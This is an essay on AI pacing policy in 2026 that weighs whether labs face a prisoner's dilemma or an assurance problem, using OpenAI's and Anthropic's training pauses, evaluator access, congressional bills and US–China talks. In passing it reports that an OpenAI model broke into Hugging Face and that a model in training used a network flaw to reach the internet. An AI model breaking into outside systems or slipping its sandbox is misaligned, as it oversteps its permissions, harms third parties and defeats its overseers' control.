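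The best evidence of whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem would be what a company does after it learns that its rivals really have slowed down. In a dilemma it would speed up, and in an assurance problem it would slow down too. Public promises to slow down if others do are weak evidence, because a company in a dilemma also gains by persuading its rivals to slow down. Support for a binding law doesn't distinguish the two problems either, since even in a dilemma both companies do better if both slow down (3 each) than if both race (1 each). A company's private forecasts of what it would gain by racing while its rivals held back would be much more useful than its promises or its support for a law.

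### The first pauses

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country or worldwide reach a given level of capability. Sam Altman said that OpenAI might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

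Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after its model broke into Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

By 11 September Altman had discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training might therefore have helped OpenAI commercially by freeing chips for customers.

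The next day Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

OpenAI stopped training again that month, after a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access on 20 September. The halt covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the company's November account of how it manages risk. The account also describes a "safety case" process, which requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. The company accepts that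 this slows releases.

Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI's customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model.

| Start | Restraint | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its frontier training | Two weeks for one kind of training | The Hugging Face break-in and possible "Critical" cyber ability |
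| September | OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model got round network controls |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent; a successor followed in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident |
| November | Anthropic delays using each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days per model | An experiment in limiting self-improvement |

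Most of OpenAI's restraint followed something going wrong, which is good evidence that accidents can interrupt a race. It does not show that a company would give up a lead when its own tests look fine, and Anthropic's delay is better evidence on that question.

### What Anthropic told investors and the public

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Most news reports treated this as new, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already told investors about it in its 26 October prospectus. The company wrote there that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft, and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

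According to Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own, but the rest of its pacing plan had to apply across the industry. The company's core business plan was to "close the loop" by having AI do AI research, and it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. A month later, Amodei asked for a law setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people.

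Like Musk's call for a pause in 2023, this request is compatible with refusing to slow down alone. The warning about losing to rivals may overstate what Anthropic's managers expect, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus in case investors sue over one they left out. Still, the managers told investors that automating AI research was necessary, so they are unlikely to give it up voluntarily.

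The 14-day wait goes a little beyond what Mowshowitz found in the prospectus, since Anthropic adopted it without waiting for anyone else. If a new model let researchers work 30% faster than the previous one, two weeks without it would set them back about three days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for a law would set them back two to three weeks each time. Anthropic's wait exempts alignment and security research, but Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research.

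Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside would know whether the training delay had happened. Anthropic chose the original date and will decide when its safeguards are good enough for training to begin. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the company probably did move the date, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have been ready to start in November anyway.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay.

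### What six weeks can achieve

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose most of a typical seven-week lead.

The world gains much less time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated from a model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how AI progress works, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay.

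A rough calculation shows how six weeks can shrink so far. Suppose Anthropic produces a quarter of the industry's progress towards dangerous capabilities, and a quarter of Anthropic's contribution depends on the stage of training it has delayed. The delay then costs

42 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 2.6 days.

The figure would be 10.5 days if every frontier developer delayed the same stage for six weeks, and the full 42 days if they all stopped every kind of capabilities research for that long. The two shares are only illustrations, but with almost any reasonable values, a joint delay achieves several times as much as a delay by one company.

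Postponement is only part of the benefit. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens earlier. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If this work stops someone from stealing a model, it could matter more than three days of delay. Anthropic could have done some of it without delaying training, though with fewer of its best engineers.

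### Whether anyone followed

Rivals quickly copied one part of Amodei's plan, which was to admit independent evaluators. After his first essay, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expressed support, and Altman announced that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that the company had also accepted independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's example probably affected when OpenAI acted, but OpenAI was already under pressure after the Hugging Face break-in.

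Amodei calls his theory of how such practices spread the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but warns that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered, and other companies may then copy it based on false information.

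Hiring pressure should work best for practices that recruits can see and that rivals can adopt at low cost. Delaying training is more expensive, and no rival appears to have matched Anthropic's delay by early December. Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that neither company proposed stopping development.

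*People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI, recalls the September halt and says it was a real competitive disadvantage. It argues that without shared standards, a developer that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same. This describes an assurance problem, but the document is only a public statement.

Anthropic chose its delay by October, soon after OpenAI's 11-day halt, but it may not have been responding to OpenAI's restraint. OpenAI appears to have disclosed the halt only in November, so Anthropic may not have known about it, and both companies were also reacting to that summer's accidents. If Anthropic's rivals bring their own large training runs forward to exploit the gap before it resumes pretraining, that would suggest a dilemma.

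### Proving that a company has slowed down

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. It argued that all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

OpenAI's evaluators will supply some of that proof. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, Goodfire will study models as they train, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Evaluators that follow a training run can notice if it stops. But their task is to check how safe the models are, and a company could pause the run they are watching while starting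 another elsewhere. Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

Developers would also need a common measure of capability. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also measures it on private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. This seems too pessimistic about measuring large differences between models, but a limit needs a precise boundary, and companies would argue over every model close to it.

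An older proposal avoids part of this problem. *Coordinated Pausing* examines how developers could pause together if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The result of a safety test would trigger the pause, so companies would not need to agree in advance on a date or a single score. They would need to trust one another to report bad results, and a company that expects bad results to lead to a pause has a reason not to look for them. Competition law could be another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back products may resemble a cartel.

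### What Congress could add

A law could help with either kind of problem, because it can require proof and punish companies that race. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a ban on passing certain capability levels without better safeguards. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release. OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between developers, and Diario TI points out that it names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits.

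Congress has several bills to choose from. In early December, Transformer described three major ones, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

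Requiring approval before release would not restrict the part of the race that worries Amodei most. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so it could keep accelerating while it waited for permission to sell. Speed limits would restrict that part of the race, but at the recent rate, the lead among AI models could change ten times or more in 18 months.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would penalize racing to build superintelligence and remove the reward for building it, provided that the law could define superintelligence and inspectors could detect attempts to build it. Amodei rejects a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose great benefits, and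 that companies can build AI safely.

Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could satisfy any requirement for risk reports on paper without being much more cautious. He notes that Anthropic already has one document for California's law and a separate policy of its own. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress think tank, recommend starting with steps that would have few downsides if the danger proved exaggerated, so that the government has the option of slowing AI research later.

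Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of an AI law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house. Courts may act sooner. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and what it says are dozens of similar failures. A large judgment would make carelessness more expensive for every developer, though it would come after the harm.

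### Talks between the United States and China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most in most cases. If the lead is six months and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies keep theirs, it disappears after a year. If Chinese companies also slow down by a quarter because they have fewer new American models to copy, it lasts two years. So the United States could slow down on its own for some time, but not indefinitely.

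The first reactions to Amodei's plan were negative in both countries. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This suspicion had some basis, because the plan combined cooperation on safety with continued limits on chip exports. Those limits extend the American lead, which makes it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also give China less reason to accept any agreement.

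In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. A hotline could help each side learn that the other has had an accident and takes it seriously, but it could not show whether either side had stopped training.

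The AI Futures Project has proposed a much larger bargain, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest, and calls its methods for preventing cheating "pretty far-out". The AI Futures Project now thinks it may be better to begin with American regulation. That would let the United States try inspectors and rules on its own companies before asking China to accept them.
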